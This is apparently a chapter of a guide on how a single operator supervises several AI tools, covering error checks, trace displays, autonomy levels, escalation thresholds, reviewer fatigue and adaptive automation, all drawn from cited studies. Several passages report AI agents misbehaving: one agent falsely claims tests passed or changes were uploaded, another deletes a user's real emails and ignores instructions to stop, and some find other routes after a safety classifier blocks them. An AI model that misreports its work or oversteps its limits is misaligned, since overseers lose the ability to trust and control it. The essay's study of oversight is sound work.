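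The operator also has to take the currency, amount and date from the original invoice. If the tool misread 3 April as 4 March, it would use the 4 March rate of 0.70 and enter $1,680. An operator who copied the date from the tool's entry would look up the same wrong rate and miss the error. Checking the conversion also would not show whether the company had already paid the invoice, so the operator has to search the accounts separately.

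How much a passed check should reassure the operator depends on the failure rate *f* and the catch rate *c*. If the check never rejects correct work, the chance that an item is wrong even though it passed is

*f*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *fc*)

If a tool fails on 15% of foreign invoices and a check catches 90% of those failures, an output that passes the check has a 0.015/0.865, or about 1.7%, chance of being wrong. If the check catches only 40%, the chance is 9.6%. If the check can't detect the error, the chance stays at 15% however many times the operator repeats the check.

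The easiest way to design such a check is to start with the errors already found in graded samples and ask what would look different if the item being checked had the same fault. In a contract summary, for example, the likely fault may be an omission. To catch it, the operator has to pick out the clauses that matter in the contract, such as the notice period, and look for them in the summary. Checking each statement in the summary against the contract can't reveal a missing clause.

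The operator can also ask a tool to write tests, but should know what each one covers. A coding agent that gets the refund rules wrong in its code may make the same mistake in its tests.

### Displays that help people find errors

A trace is the record of steps that an agent shows its user. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how to present traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that browses websites for its user.

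The first study used the ordinary trace, a long list of actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A cited answer linked phrases in the text to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification.

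Each display came with different tasks and only two wrong answers, so these figures can't show which is best. People also took longest with the specification. Their explanations suggest that the flowchart did badly because it led several of them to accept a wrong answer when the agent's steps seemed reasonable. A sensible plan can still go wrong if the agent forgets a filter or reads the wrong price.

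The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new display that combined the specification with links into the trace. People judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, which is not a meaningful difference. They took 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one, but the difference is uncertain because the study had so few people. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

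The check marks may have contributed to this false confidence. The display showed a green check mark beside a requirement whenever the agent's trace contained a claim that the requirement had been met, even if it hadn't. The list of assumptions seems more worth copying, because people used it to find errors and it drew their attention to choices they might have made differently. The summariser's list could include, for example, the assumption that a March amendment replaced the original payment terms.

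Software can also test each requirement. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes a display for several agents working on one job, such as planning a trip. The user confirms a set of goals, and the system turns them into conditions that a program can check. While the agents work, the display shows progress on each goal and hides the individual steps. If the outbound flight clashes with an evening show, the display highlights both goals and suggests fixes, and only the affected part of the work stops.

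The operator with four tools could use a similar program to recalculate every foreign invoice, or to flag a delivery date promised by email that is later than the one in the supplier's contract. Such checks would miss any error that nobody had thought to check for, and the display would still look reassuring.

Combining conditions into one score can also hide a failure. OrchVis reports whether a goal has been achieved, along with a score that adds the share of essential conditions met to a weighted share of optional ones. With a weight of 0.5, a plan that met three of four essential conditions and every optional one would score 1.25, while a plan that met all the essential conditions and no optional ones would score 1. An operator who looked only at the score would prefer the plan that fails. Zhou has not yet tested the design with users, so it doesn't show that such a display works.

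### Summaries, full logs and links

Most agents finish with a summary of what they did. It takes seconds to read and helps a supervisor decide where to look next, but it omits most of the agent's actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 real sessions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

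An incomplete report is a weak warning sign, because every summary leaves things out and reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's code. False claims are more worrying. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload. Reports also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it, so a summary may be least informative about changes to the plan.

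The full log is the best record for finding out how a run went wrong. Software records it as the agent acts, so it doesn't depend on the agent's own account. But the log is long, and much of it may not help a reader check the answer. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined 96 runs by web-browsing agents and found that only 25% of the steps were needed to verify the answer. The rest were steps such as scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. The order of a log can also make findings hard to compare. *Atlas* (2026), a study of how researchers make sense of long agent runs, points out that a reader may have to jump between distant entries and remember the details.

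Showing an agent's log as a picture may help people find its errors. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about what coding agents had done and where they had gone wrong. Answers were faster and more accurate with the visual version than with the ordinary text log. However, the questions were multiple-choice, and answering those is easier than noticing an unexpected error.

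Links from the answer to the evidence are a compromise. HANSEL picks out the web pages that an agent relied on and opens them as the agent saw them, with the same search terms and filters. An ordinary link to a shop's website won't show that the agent forgot to sort by price. Fourteen people checked eight answers each, half of them with HANSEL and half with ordinary links. Both versions also offered the full log. When people reached the correct answer, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 without. They got 46 of 56 answers right with it and 42 of 56 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

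The links can also be incomplete. HANSEL found 86% of the pages that human reviewers considered necessary. It can't link to a page that the agent never opened, so every link may support the price the agent found even if the agent missed a cheaper supplier.

Links still seem best for routine checks, provided they lead to evidence that would expose an error. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking a claim such as "all tests pass" to the action that verified it, and marking the claim if no such action exists. The coding agent's display could then show the test run, or a warning that there wasn't one. A one-line summary is enough to show the operator which tool to look at, and the full log can stay closed until the operator needs to find out why a check failed.

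## Choosing how much each tool may do before asking

A display shows the operator what a tool has done, but by then an email may have reached the customer. The operator therefore sets each tool's autonomy level, which is how much it may do before it must ask, report or stop. The email tool could suggest a reply, send one after the operator approves it, or send it immediately and keep a record. A tool may need different levels for different tasks. The invoice tool, for example, is reliable on standard invoices but unreliable on foreign ones.

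### Scales of autonomy

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a scale of ten levels for remotely controlled undersea equipment. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, give a version that runs roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
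| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone |

Levels 5 and 6 differ most when the operator is busy elsewhere, because an unanswered request stops the tool at level 5 but lets it go ahead at level 6. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, simulated drones at level 6 fired unless their operator objected within 30 seconds. Someone with four tools will often miss a window that short, and then level 6 gives no more protection than level 7.

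Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage. The email tool might look up an order, work out by itself whether the customer qualifies for a refund, and draft a reply for the operator to send.

Sheridan was later surprised at how seriously people had taken the ten levels. More automation doesn't always mean less human control, and critics object that a single scale implies it does. For example, if the email tool starts to attach the order record to each draft, it does more of the work, but the operator still decides what goes out.

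A newer scale describes the person's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five roles, which for a coding agent could look like this:

| Role of the user | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and works, and the agent helps on request | The agent completes a line of code |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The agent writes tests while the user writes the code |
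| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | The agent asks which payment methods to offer |
| Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | The agent asks before it publishes a change |
| Observer | The user can only watch the log and switch the agent off | The agent publishes the change |

Their "operator" does most of the work personally, unlike the operator with four tools, who is usually an approver and sometimes a consultant.

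Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability and from the actions available to it. A very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every action. An agent that can only use a calculator might run unsupervised all day and do little harm. The operator can therefore limit a tool's autonomy or the actions available to it. For example, the email tool could ask before it grants a large refund, or it could have no access to large refunds.

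To find the least human involvement an agent needs, Feng and colleagues suggest running it on test tasks with no help, then adding approvals, advice and closer collaboration in turn until it succeeds often enough. They have not tried this yet, and a helper in a test is probably more attentive than an operator at the end of a working day.

### Setting a level for each task class

An operator can set a level from the failure rate, the cost of a failure, whether anyone can undo it, and how likely it is to come to light. One way to combine these is the following procedure:

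1. List the actions that nobody can undo. If one of them could ruin the company, remove the tool's ability to do it, however rarely the tool fails.
2. For everything else, compare the loss that one check prevents with the value of the operator's time.
3. If a check is worth doing, decide whether it has to come before the action or can wait.
4. Add up the minutes. If they exceed the attention budget, give the tool less work or make its actions easier to undo.

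If the operator's time is worth $40 an hour, checks are worth doing for foreign invoices, emails and code changes. Standard invoices and summaries need only the random checks.

Timing depends on how much of the harm a later check can still undo. If that share is *r*, asking first instead of checking later is worth

failure rate × catch rate × cost × (1 − *r*)

For an email, an apology might undo a tenth of the harm, so asking first is worth 0.02 × 0.9 × 100 × 0.9, or $1.62. For a foreign invoice, all of the harm can be undone until the company pays (*r* = 1), so asking before each entry is worth nothing. The tool can enter all four invoices, and the operator can check them together before payment. The tool should ask for approval just before the step that is hard to reverse, which is often later than the step where it makes its mistake.

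Two recent frameworks for AI agents give similar advice without the arithmetic. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a step that only reads information may need no interruption, while one that changes something may need confirmation. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends previews or approval for high-impact actions, and logging low-risk ones to check later. It also favours drafts, trial runs and recycle bins, all of which increase *r*.

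Being able to undo a mistake helps only if somebody notices it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that software is unusual because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified lawyer.

For the four tools, the procedure gives these settings:

| Task class | Can the operator undo a failure? | Will it come to light? | Setting |
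|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-currency invoices | Yes, until payment | Rarely | Enter alone; operator checks each before payment |
| Customer emails | Hardly | Sometimes, through a complaint | Draft only; operator approves each before it goes out |
| Code changes | Usually, by restoring the old version | Often | Work alone on a test copy; ask before changing the payment page or customer records |
| Standard invoices | Yes, until payment | Rarely | Enter alone; random checks |
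| Summaries | Yes, until somebody acts on them | Almost never | Write alone; random checks, and a full check before the company signs a contract |

The budget leaves time to review only eight of the 20 code changes each day. At $200 per failure, the other 12 cause an expected loss of $240 a day. If being able to restore the old version quickly halved that loss, it would save $120 a day, slightly more than the eight reviews prevent. An hour is therefore probably better spent setting up such a system than reviewing. If more than eight changes a day involve the payment page or customer records, the operator should give the agent fewer of those tasks, or the queue will grow or the reviews will become more rushed.

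The decision for standard invoices is close. Checking every one would pay for itself if the failure rate were above 0.74%, and the estimate of 0.5% is uncertain. The operator should continue the random checks and be ready to tighten the setting. For a new task class with no graded sample, starting with approval of every item is safer.

### What happens when the automation breaks down

The procedure treats each failure separately, but a high autonomy level may also make the operator worse at taking over. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments from aviation, process control and similar fields, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They ranked a system as more automated if it had a higher level within a stage or also automated a later stage. They calculated how consistently people's performance rose or fell with that rank, on a scale from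 −1 to 1.

Onnasch and colleagues found that people with more automation tended to perform better while the system worked (0.51). When it broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand, those who had had more automation tended to do worse (−0.34). They also tended to know less about what was going on (−0.29). Workload fell with more automation, though this result was less certain.

The harm seemed most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. An email tool makes that change when it recommends a refund instead of just setting out the customer's order history and the refund policy. Where the operator may have to take over at short notice, this is a reason to let the tool do the analysis and leave the choice to a person.

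The evidence for this is modest. Only nine of the experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, and the scores measure how consistent the pattern was but not how large. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. People in these experiments also knew that they had to take over, which they wouldn't know in a silent failure. An operator with four tools can't do all of the tools' work by hand anyway, so some loss of manual performance may be worth accepting.

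### Approving every step or stepping in

An operator who approves every step sees each action before it can do harm. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks they had assigned. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

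Some participants approved or refused every action. Others had an AI model that allowed eight actions and asked about ten. Another group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 |
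| AI model decides when to ask | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 |
| Rules written in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 |

The rules did worst mainly because people postponed the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who were asked about every action approved only 40% of the unrequested ones. Some of the rule writers joined the study later, without random assignment, and the gap between the top two arrangements could be chance. Some participants may have welcomed the $12 travel insurance that counted as an overstep. Still, the AI model had asked about all seven unrequested actions in that group, so a person approved every one that went ahead.

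Answering eighteen requests takes about two minutes, but a coding agent can make hundreds in a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of plans. The difference suggests that people think harder about plans, although most single actions are presumably safe and people may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

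Many users turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but permits whatever the script contains.

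The alternative is to let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues for this with usage data from the same coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. People also interrupted more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns among those with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.

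According to Anthropic, experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when it matters. It also reports that between August and December 2025, its staff's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. It concludes that regulators should not require approval of every action, because such a rule would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer.

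The explanation is plausible, but the data can't show that oversight improved, because nobody counted the errors users missed. Suppose a beginner's agent goes wrong in six of 100 turns and the beginner stops it five times. Later, on harder tasks, the agent goes wrong in 18 of 100 turns and the same person stops it nine times. Interruptions have nearly doubled, but the share of errors caught has fallen from 83% to 50%.

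Interruptions could also rise without any change in how carefully people watch. Someone who approves each step can correct the agent when it asks, but someone who has turned off the requests has to interrupt it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks and that its default settings push beginners towards approval. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the start from those who gave up. Not every interruption concerns a mistake, since 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Dissanayake and colleagues likewise conclude that a person's activity does not show whether they are overseeing an agent effectively.

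The operator also needs enough time to step in, and the tool has to stop when told to. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, and gives sending an email to a customer as an example. For the coding agent, the operator can therefore allow most steps and approve only the plan and the few changes that are hard to undo. Being able to interrupt the email tool offers little protection, because its main job is sending emails, which can't be undone.

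### Escalation thresholds

Rather than approve every action or none, the operator can use a filter to select the cases that need a person. A tool, or a filter placed over it, escalates a case by passing the decision to the operator. Typically the filter gives each case a risk score and escalates those above a threshold. With a lower threshold, the filter misses fewer risky cases but raises more false alarms.

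Suppose that a filter scores the email tool's 100 daily replies from 0 to 100. On average two replies are bad.

| Threshold | Bad replies escalated | Sound replies escalated | Share of escalated replies that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.4 of 2 | 4.9 of 98 | 22% |
| 20 | 1.9 of 2 | 39.2 of 98 | 5% |

Most alarms are false in both cases because bad replies are rare. The lower threshold gives the operator about 35 more emails to read, which costs $23 of time and prevents $45 of loss at a catch rate of 90%. Compared with reading all 100 emails, it saves 59 minutes and allows $9 more loss. The operator could spend that time on nearly four more code reviews, which would prevent about $55 of loss.

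This assumes the catch rate stays at 90% when 19 of every 20 alarms are false. If the rate fell below about 66%, the operator would catch fewer bad replies with the lower threshold than with the higher one.

The same trade-off appeared when Yan had an AI model sort software tools by what they could do, so that a program could enforce a user's "never" rules. The model failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and stopped 4% that it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The model was confident about many of its mistakes, so those cases were not sent to the user.

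A filter can also return decisions to the user after repeated blocks. In the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier blocks actions that look dangerous, and the agent tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user about each action. The user doesn't have to review every isolated block, but an agent may find another route to the same harm before it reaches either limit.

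### When more escalation makes things worse

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, studies what happens if the reviewer gets tired. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take and labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or a block. A filter scores each action, lets the low scores through and sends the rest to a reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

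*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews, 60% by the 45th, and only 20% from the 65th onwards. A dangerous action can therefore get through because the filter never escalated it or because the reviewer was too tired to notice.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything goes to the reviewer |
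|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating 64% of the actions reduces the number of reviews from 125 to 80. The filter lets some dangerous actions through without review, but the reviewer is less tired when checking the others. In total, about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions get through, compared with about 47 if the reviewer checks everything.

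This result follows from an assumed fatigue curve, as in most of the FALCON tests. Turan chose the slope and the 20% floor without fitting them to any real person, and says so. If the reviewer never tired, escalating everything would let nothing dangerous through.

The order of the reviews also matters. If the reviewer handled the same 80 actions first and then, tired, the other 45, the results for the first 80 would not change, and the reviewer would still catch a fifth of the dangerous actions among the rest. Escalating everything would then let less danger through than escalating 64%. In the model, the extra reviews do harm because they come between the important ones. An operator can avoid this by sorting finished invoices by risk, but an agent that has stopped to wait for permission needs an answer when it asks.

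In its August 2026 announcement of auto mode, Anthropic reports a study of 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The direction fits Turan's curve, but these testers caught only about one dangerous command in six when they were fresh, whereas the model's reviewer starts at 100%. If real operators are like these testers, sending them fewer requests would help but would not make them good reviewers.

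Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study compares different people at different points. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an operator would. Anthropic used the results to promote auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on the study in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), accepts that constant requests won't make people behave safely, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands.

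In Yan's experiment, people blocked about 60% of unrequested actions, which was better than the testers did. They may have done better because they answered only 18 requests, because each request described the action in plain words and included the recipient or the amount, or because the tasks were different. Plain descriptions are easy to provide, so an operator has little reason to wait for better evidence before using them.

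Changes over months are harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in open-source projects, in 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews, and reviewers who became more approving tended to cut their comments most.

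Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. The number of reviews a person had done predicted approval better than the date did, which suggests that updates to the agents don't explain the whole change. But the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. People may also have learned to give agents better instructions, so that the code improved and needed fewer comments. Without knowing how many defects got through, we can't tell how much of the change was fatigue and how much was deserved trust.

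### When to take back control

A filter judges one action at a time, but an error can also help predict what will happen next. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that tried to read a file from the wrong place and later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already seen the code for that step. Their model covers both wrong actions and wrong claims about the project.

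The model is a Hawkes process, in which every incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. Suppose an agent normally has 0.1 incidents an hour, and each incident adds 0.5 to that rate, an effect that halves every hour. The rate is 0.6 just after an incident and about 0.16 three hours later if there are no more incidents.

The researchers checked whether real incidents cluster in this way, using records of coding agents from five software projects. They fitted the model to some sessions and tested it on 78 others, which contained 52 incidents. It predicted these incidents better than a similar model that ignored earlier incidents. It also did better on a separate set of 9,017 decisions by agents, 270 of which were failures. The labels are provisional and the analysis is exploratory.

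Incidents could also cluster because some jobs are harder than others. Either way, an operator who has just found an error should look more closely at the rest of the run. But correcting the error early will prevent later ones only if one error causes another.

The researchers then simulated a project in which control can pass between an autonomous agent and a person who works with AI help. A learning program sets how much the person checks and how urgently to hand over control. Its objective is to maximise project quality minus penalties for human work, instability and handovers. After incidents, the program becomes more likely to give control to the person. After a period without incidents, it reduces checking and becomes more likely to return control to the agent.

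How much the person works depends heavily on the assumptions. When the agent started in control, the person had control 0.9% of the time if each incident had half its normal effect on later ones, 46.4% with the normal effect, and 73.6% with one and a half times the normal effect. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 75% to 125% of normal reduced human control from 76% to 13.7%. When handovers cost more, the program switched less often and tended to leave control with whoever had started.

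The learned policy scored better than leaving either the supervisor or the agent in control throughout, but only in simulation. The model assumes that checking reduces the spread of errors and that the supervisor learns of each incident as it happens. When failures are silent, a period without reported incidents may only mean that nobody noticed them, so Yan and colleagues' rule could return control to an agent that is still making mistakes. An operator who uses a rule like this should grade some recent work before loosening the setting again. The model also leaves out the supervisor's attention, which can be another reason to change how much a tool may do.

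## Adjusting autonomy to the operator's attention

The settings for the four tools assume that the operator has 240 minutes a day for checking. On a day with a supplier visit and a broken-down delivery van, the operator may have only 120 minutes and be distracted during them. Adaptive automation changes its level of autonomy with the situation or the operator's state. Researchers see it as a promising remedy for the side effects of heavy automation, such as complacency and fading manual skills, according to a review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). With AI tools, it is hard to know whether to raise or lower autonomy. A tool that does more saves the operator time, but a distracted operator is less likely to notice its mistakes.

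### How adaptive automation works

The process has four steps, which repeat through the day:

1. Estimate the operator's state. For AI tools, this means how many minutes the operator has for checking and what share of errors they would catch at the moment.
2. Compare that with what the tools demand. Checking the foreign invoices, the emails and eight code changes takes 232 minutes a day.
3. If the two don't match, change the tools' autonomy or their workload. A tool might go ahead without approval, hold its work for later, or stop starting new jobs.
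4. Change back when the operator's attention recovers.

The last step, which is easy to forget, is for automation to scale itself down when things become quieter. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* recommends this because people with too little to do also lose track of events, and the consequences can be just as bad as those of overload. The goal is to keep the workload within a range, so on a slow afternoon the operator with four tools might take on extra random checks.

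Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) stress in their framework for adaptive systems that the trigger for a change and the response to it are separate choices. A packed calendar, for example, could lead to fewer notifications, a stricter limit on refunds or a pause in coding work. Engineers also distinguish adaptive systems, which change their own level of autonomy, from adaptable ones, which leave the change to the person. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the aircraft autopilot as an example of an adaptable system, because the pilot can adjust it at any time.

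### What can trigger a change

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists events, task performance, physiology, models of the operator, and combinations of these as possible triggers for adjusting autonomy. The table adds gaze and the operator's own statement, and the delays it gives are approximate.

| Trigger | What it measures | Delay | Main source of error |
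|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A change in the work or the calendar, such as a meeting | None, if somebody planned for it | Overload that nobody foresaw |
| Task performance | Planted errors caught, or speed of response | Until enough checks have built up | Luck in small samples |
| Gaze | Where the eyes point, and for how long | Seconds | Looking is not the same as understanding |
| Physiology | Heart rate, breathing or brain activity | Seconds to minutes | Other causes of arousal, and differences between people |
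| Workload model | Predicted demand, from queue length or time of day | None | Treats a good day and a bad day alike |
| Operator's statement | How busy or tired the operator feels | Until the operator thinks of it | People may not notice that their attention has slipped |

Task performance is the most direct measure, since the operator's job is to catch errors. Suppose the operator plants five errors among the day's 100 emails and treats two or more misses as a sign of poor attention. If the catch rate is the usual 90%, the test will give a false alarm on about 8% of days. If the rate has dropped to 45%, the test will detect the drop 87% of the time. But the operator has to get through all the emails to learn the result, so it comes too late to change how the tools work in the morning session and can only change how they work in the afternoon.

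Sensors could let a system respond faster to an operator's workload. *Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop system* (2017) describes a robot that offered help without waiting for a command, based on several physiological signs of its human partner's workload. According to the same paper, people's bodies respond very differently to the same load. A later abstract by Grace Teo and colleagues, in ScienceGate's *adaptive aiding* collection, describes this variation as a major challenge for many workload models. A heart rate that indicates strain in one person may be normal in another, so a sensor needs a baseline for each operator.

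The same gaze can mean different things even in one person. *Gaze-Informed Proactive AI Assistance for Children's Picture Exploration* (2026) describes an assistant that treats a steady gaze as a good moment to speak, but notes that a long look can also mean the viewer is thinking hard. The assistant in *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) used hesitation and rereading to guess what a reader found difficult. Most users preferred its analysis to that of a text-only assistant, but the study did not establish that they understood the material better. In work on oversight itself, Klößner, Belo and colleagues trained software to decide when to highlight events for someone watching delivery drones (*Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, 2026). The software did better than fixed rules in initial tests, but it learned from simulated eye movements.

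None of this work shows that a sensor can detect when an operator is about to miss a silent failure, and Dissanayake and colleagues could not do so reliably with gaze and heart measurements. Even a fairly good sensor would often report distraction wrongly. If an operator is distracted 10% of the time and a sensor is right 80% of the time in either state, only 31% of its "distracted" readings will be correct.

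Asking operators how attentive they are takes almost no effort. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees admitted that, when really busy, they might not notice they were working mindlessly. But in the experiment, 16 people fixed one silent defect and missed another, and after each task they rated how carefully they had checked. Their ratings were 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they fixed the defect. Asking "How carefully did I check those?" at the end of a batch may therefore work better than asking "How alert am I?" at the start. An operator who answers "not very" can check the batch again before releasing it.

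### What the experiments found

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports the best-known experiment, which temporarily gave some participants more work. In a flight simulation, participants did a tracking task and managed fuel while an automated system looked after the engines, and they had to notice when that system failed. In the middle of the second of three 30-minute sessions, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, people took it over only if they had been missing too many failures. The control groups never took it over.

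All participants were poor at noticing failures during the first 40 minutes with the automation. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups noticed significantly more failures than before. Taking over on a fixed schedule was enough to produce this improvement, so people could benefit without anyone measuring their attention. The researchers followed participants for only about 40 more minutes under automation, so it is unclear how often a person would have to repeat the manual work.

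The operator could copy this by entering the day's four foreign invoices by hand once a week, before looking at the tool's entries. This would take a few extra minutes and would also give the operator four carefully graded items. It is uncertain whether it would improve the operator's checking as it did for engine failures, because a wrong currency is harder to see than a gauge out of range.

In 2009, Parasuraman and colleagues tested the opposite change, in which automation took work away. Sixteen people each did twelve five-minute missions with one simulated aircraft and one ground vehicle. They identified targets, helped the ground vehicle when it stopped, answered radio calls and pressed a key when an icon on the map moved. In some missions they had no aid. In others, a program took over identifying targets halfway through. In the adaptive missions, the program also came on halfway through,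 but only if the person had noticed fewer than two of the four icon movements so far.

| Measure | No aid | Aid for everyone | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating for the mission (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The aid clearly helped, but the apparent advantage of making it adaptive is much harder to believe. The aid came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, so those 60 missions gave people the same help as the "aid for everyone" missions. Even if withholding the aid had raised the score in the other four from 0% to 100%, the average would have gone up by only 6.25 percentage points. The actual difference was 14.9 points, so most of it must have come from something other than the adaptation, possibly chance.

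The researchers also found that people who had needed the aid caught up with those who hadn't. Some of that would have happened without the aid, because people who do badly on a short test tend to do better on the next one. This test had only four icon movements, and someone who notices half of all such movements in the long run would score below the threshold 31% of the time. The aid also stayed on until the end of each mission, so the experiment didn't test turning it off again.

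According to the abstract of a 2011 paper by Ewart de Visser and Raja Parasuraman, reproduced on ScienceGate, people supervised air and ground vehicles with an imperfect target-recognition program of low, medium or high reliability. Overall, person and program together did better than either alone. In another experiment, the program was absent, always on, or switched on according to the task load. With the adaptive version, people reported less workload, more trust in the program and more confidence in themselves. However, trust in an unreliable program helps only if people still catch its errors.

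People may also benefit simply because the level of autonomy changes. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, adjusted autonomy based on performance in one group and elapsed time in another. The groups performed about equally well. The researchers recommended a follow-up in which each person in the time-based group gets the same changes at the same times as a partner in the performance-based group, to test whether the changes have to match the person's needs.

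The review *Teaming with Technology* is more positive, concluding that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety. That may be true compared with no automation or a badly chosen fixed level. The case for measuring the operator's state moment by moment instead of following a sensible schedule is weaker.

### Should a tool do more or less?

Giving work back to people helped in the 1996 experiment, and taking work away from them helped in the 2009 experiment. Whether AI tools should do more or less depends on what is wrong with the operator's attention. An overloaded operator has too little time for checking, although each check may be as good as ever. A distracted operator may have plenty of time but catches fewer errors in it.

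An overloaded operator who has 120 minutes instead of 240 can still check all the foreign invoices and emails, which takes 112 minutes and prevents $342 of loss. That is about three-quarters of the $457 prevented with the full 240 minutes, because the operator drops the least valuable checks. The remaining eight minutes are enough to check one random summary and one random standard invoice. There is no time for code changes, so the coding agent has to release them unreviewed or hold them.

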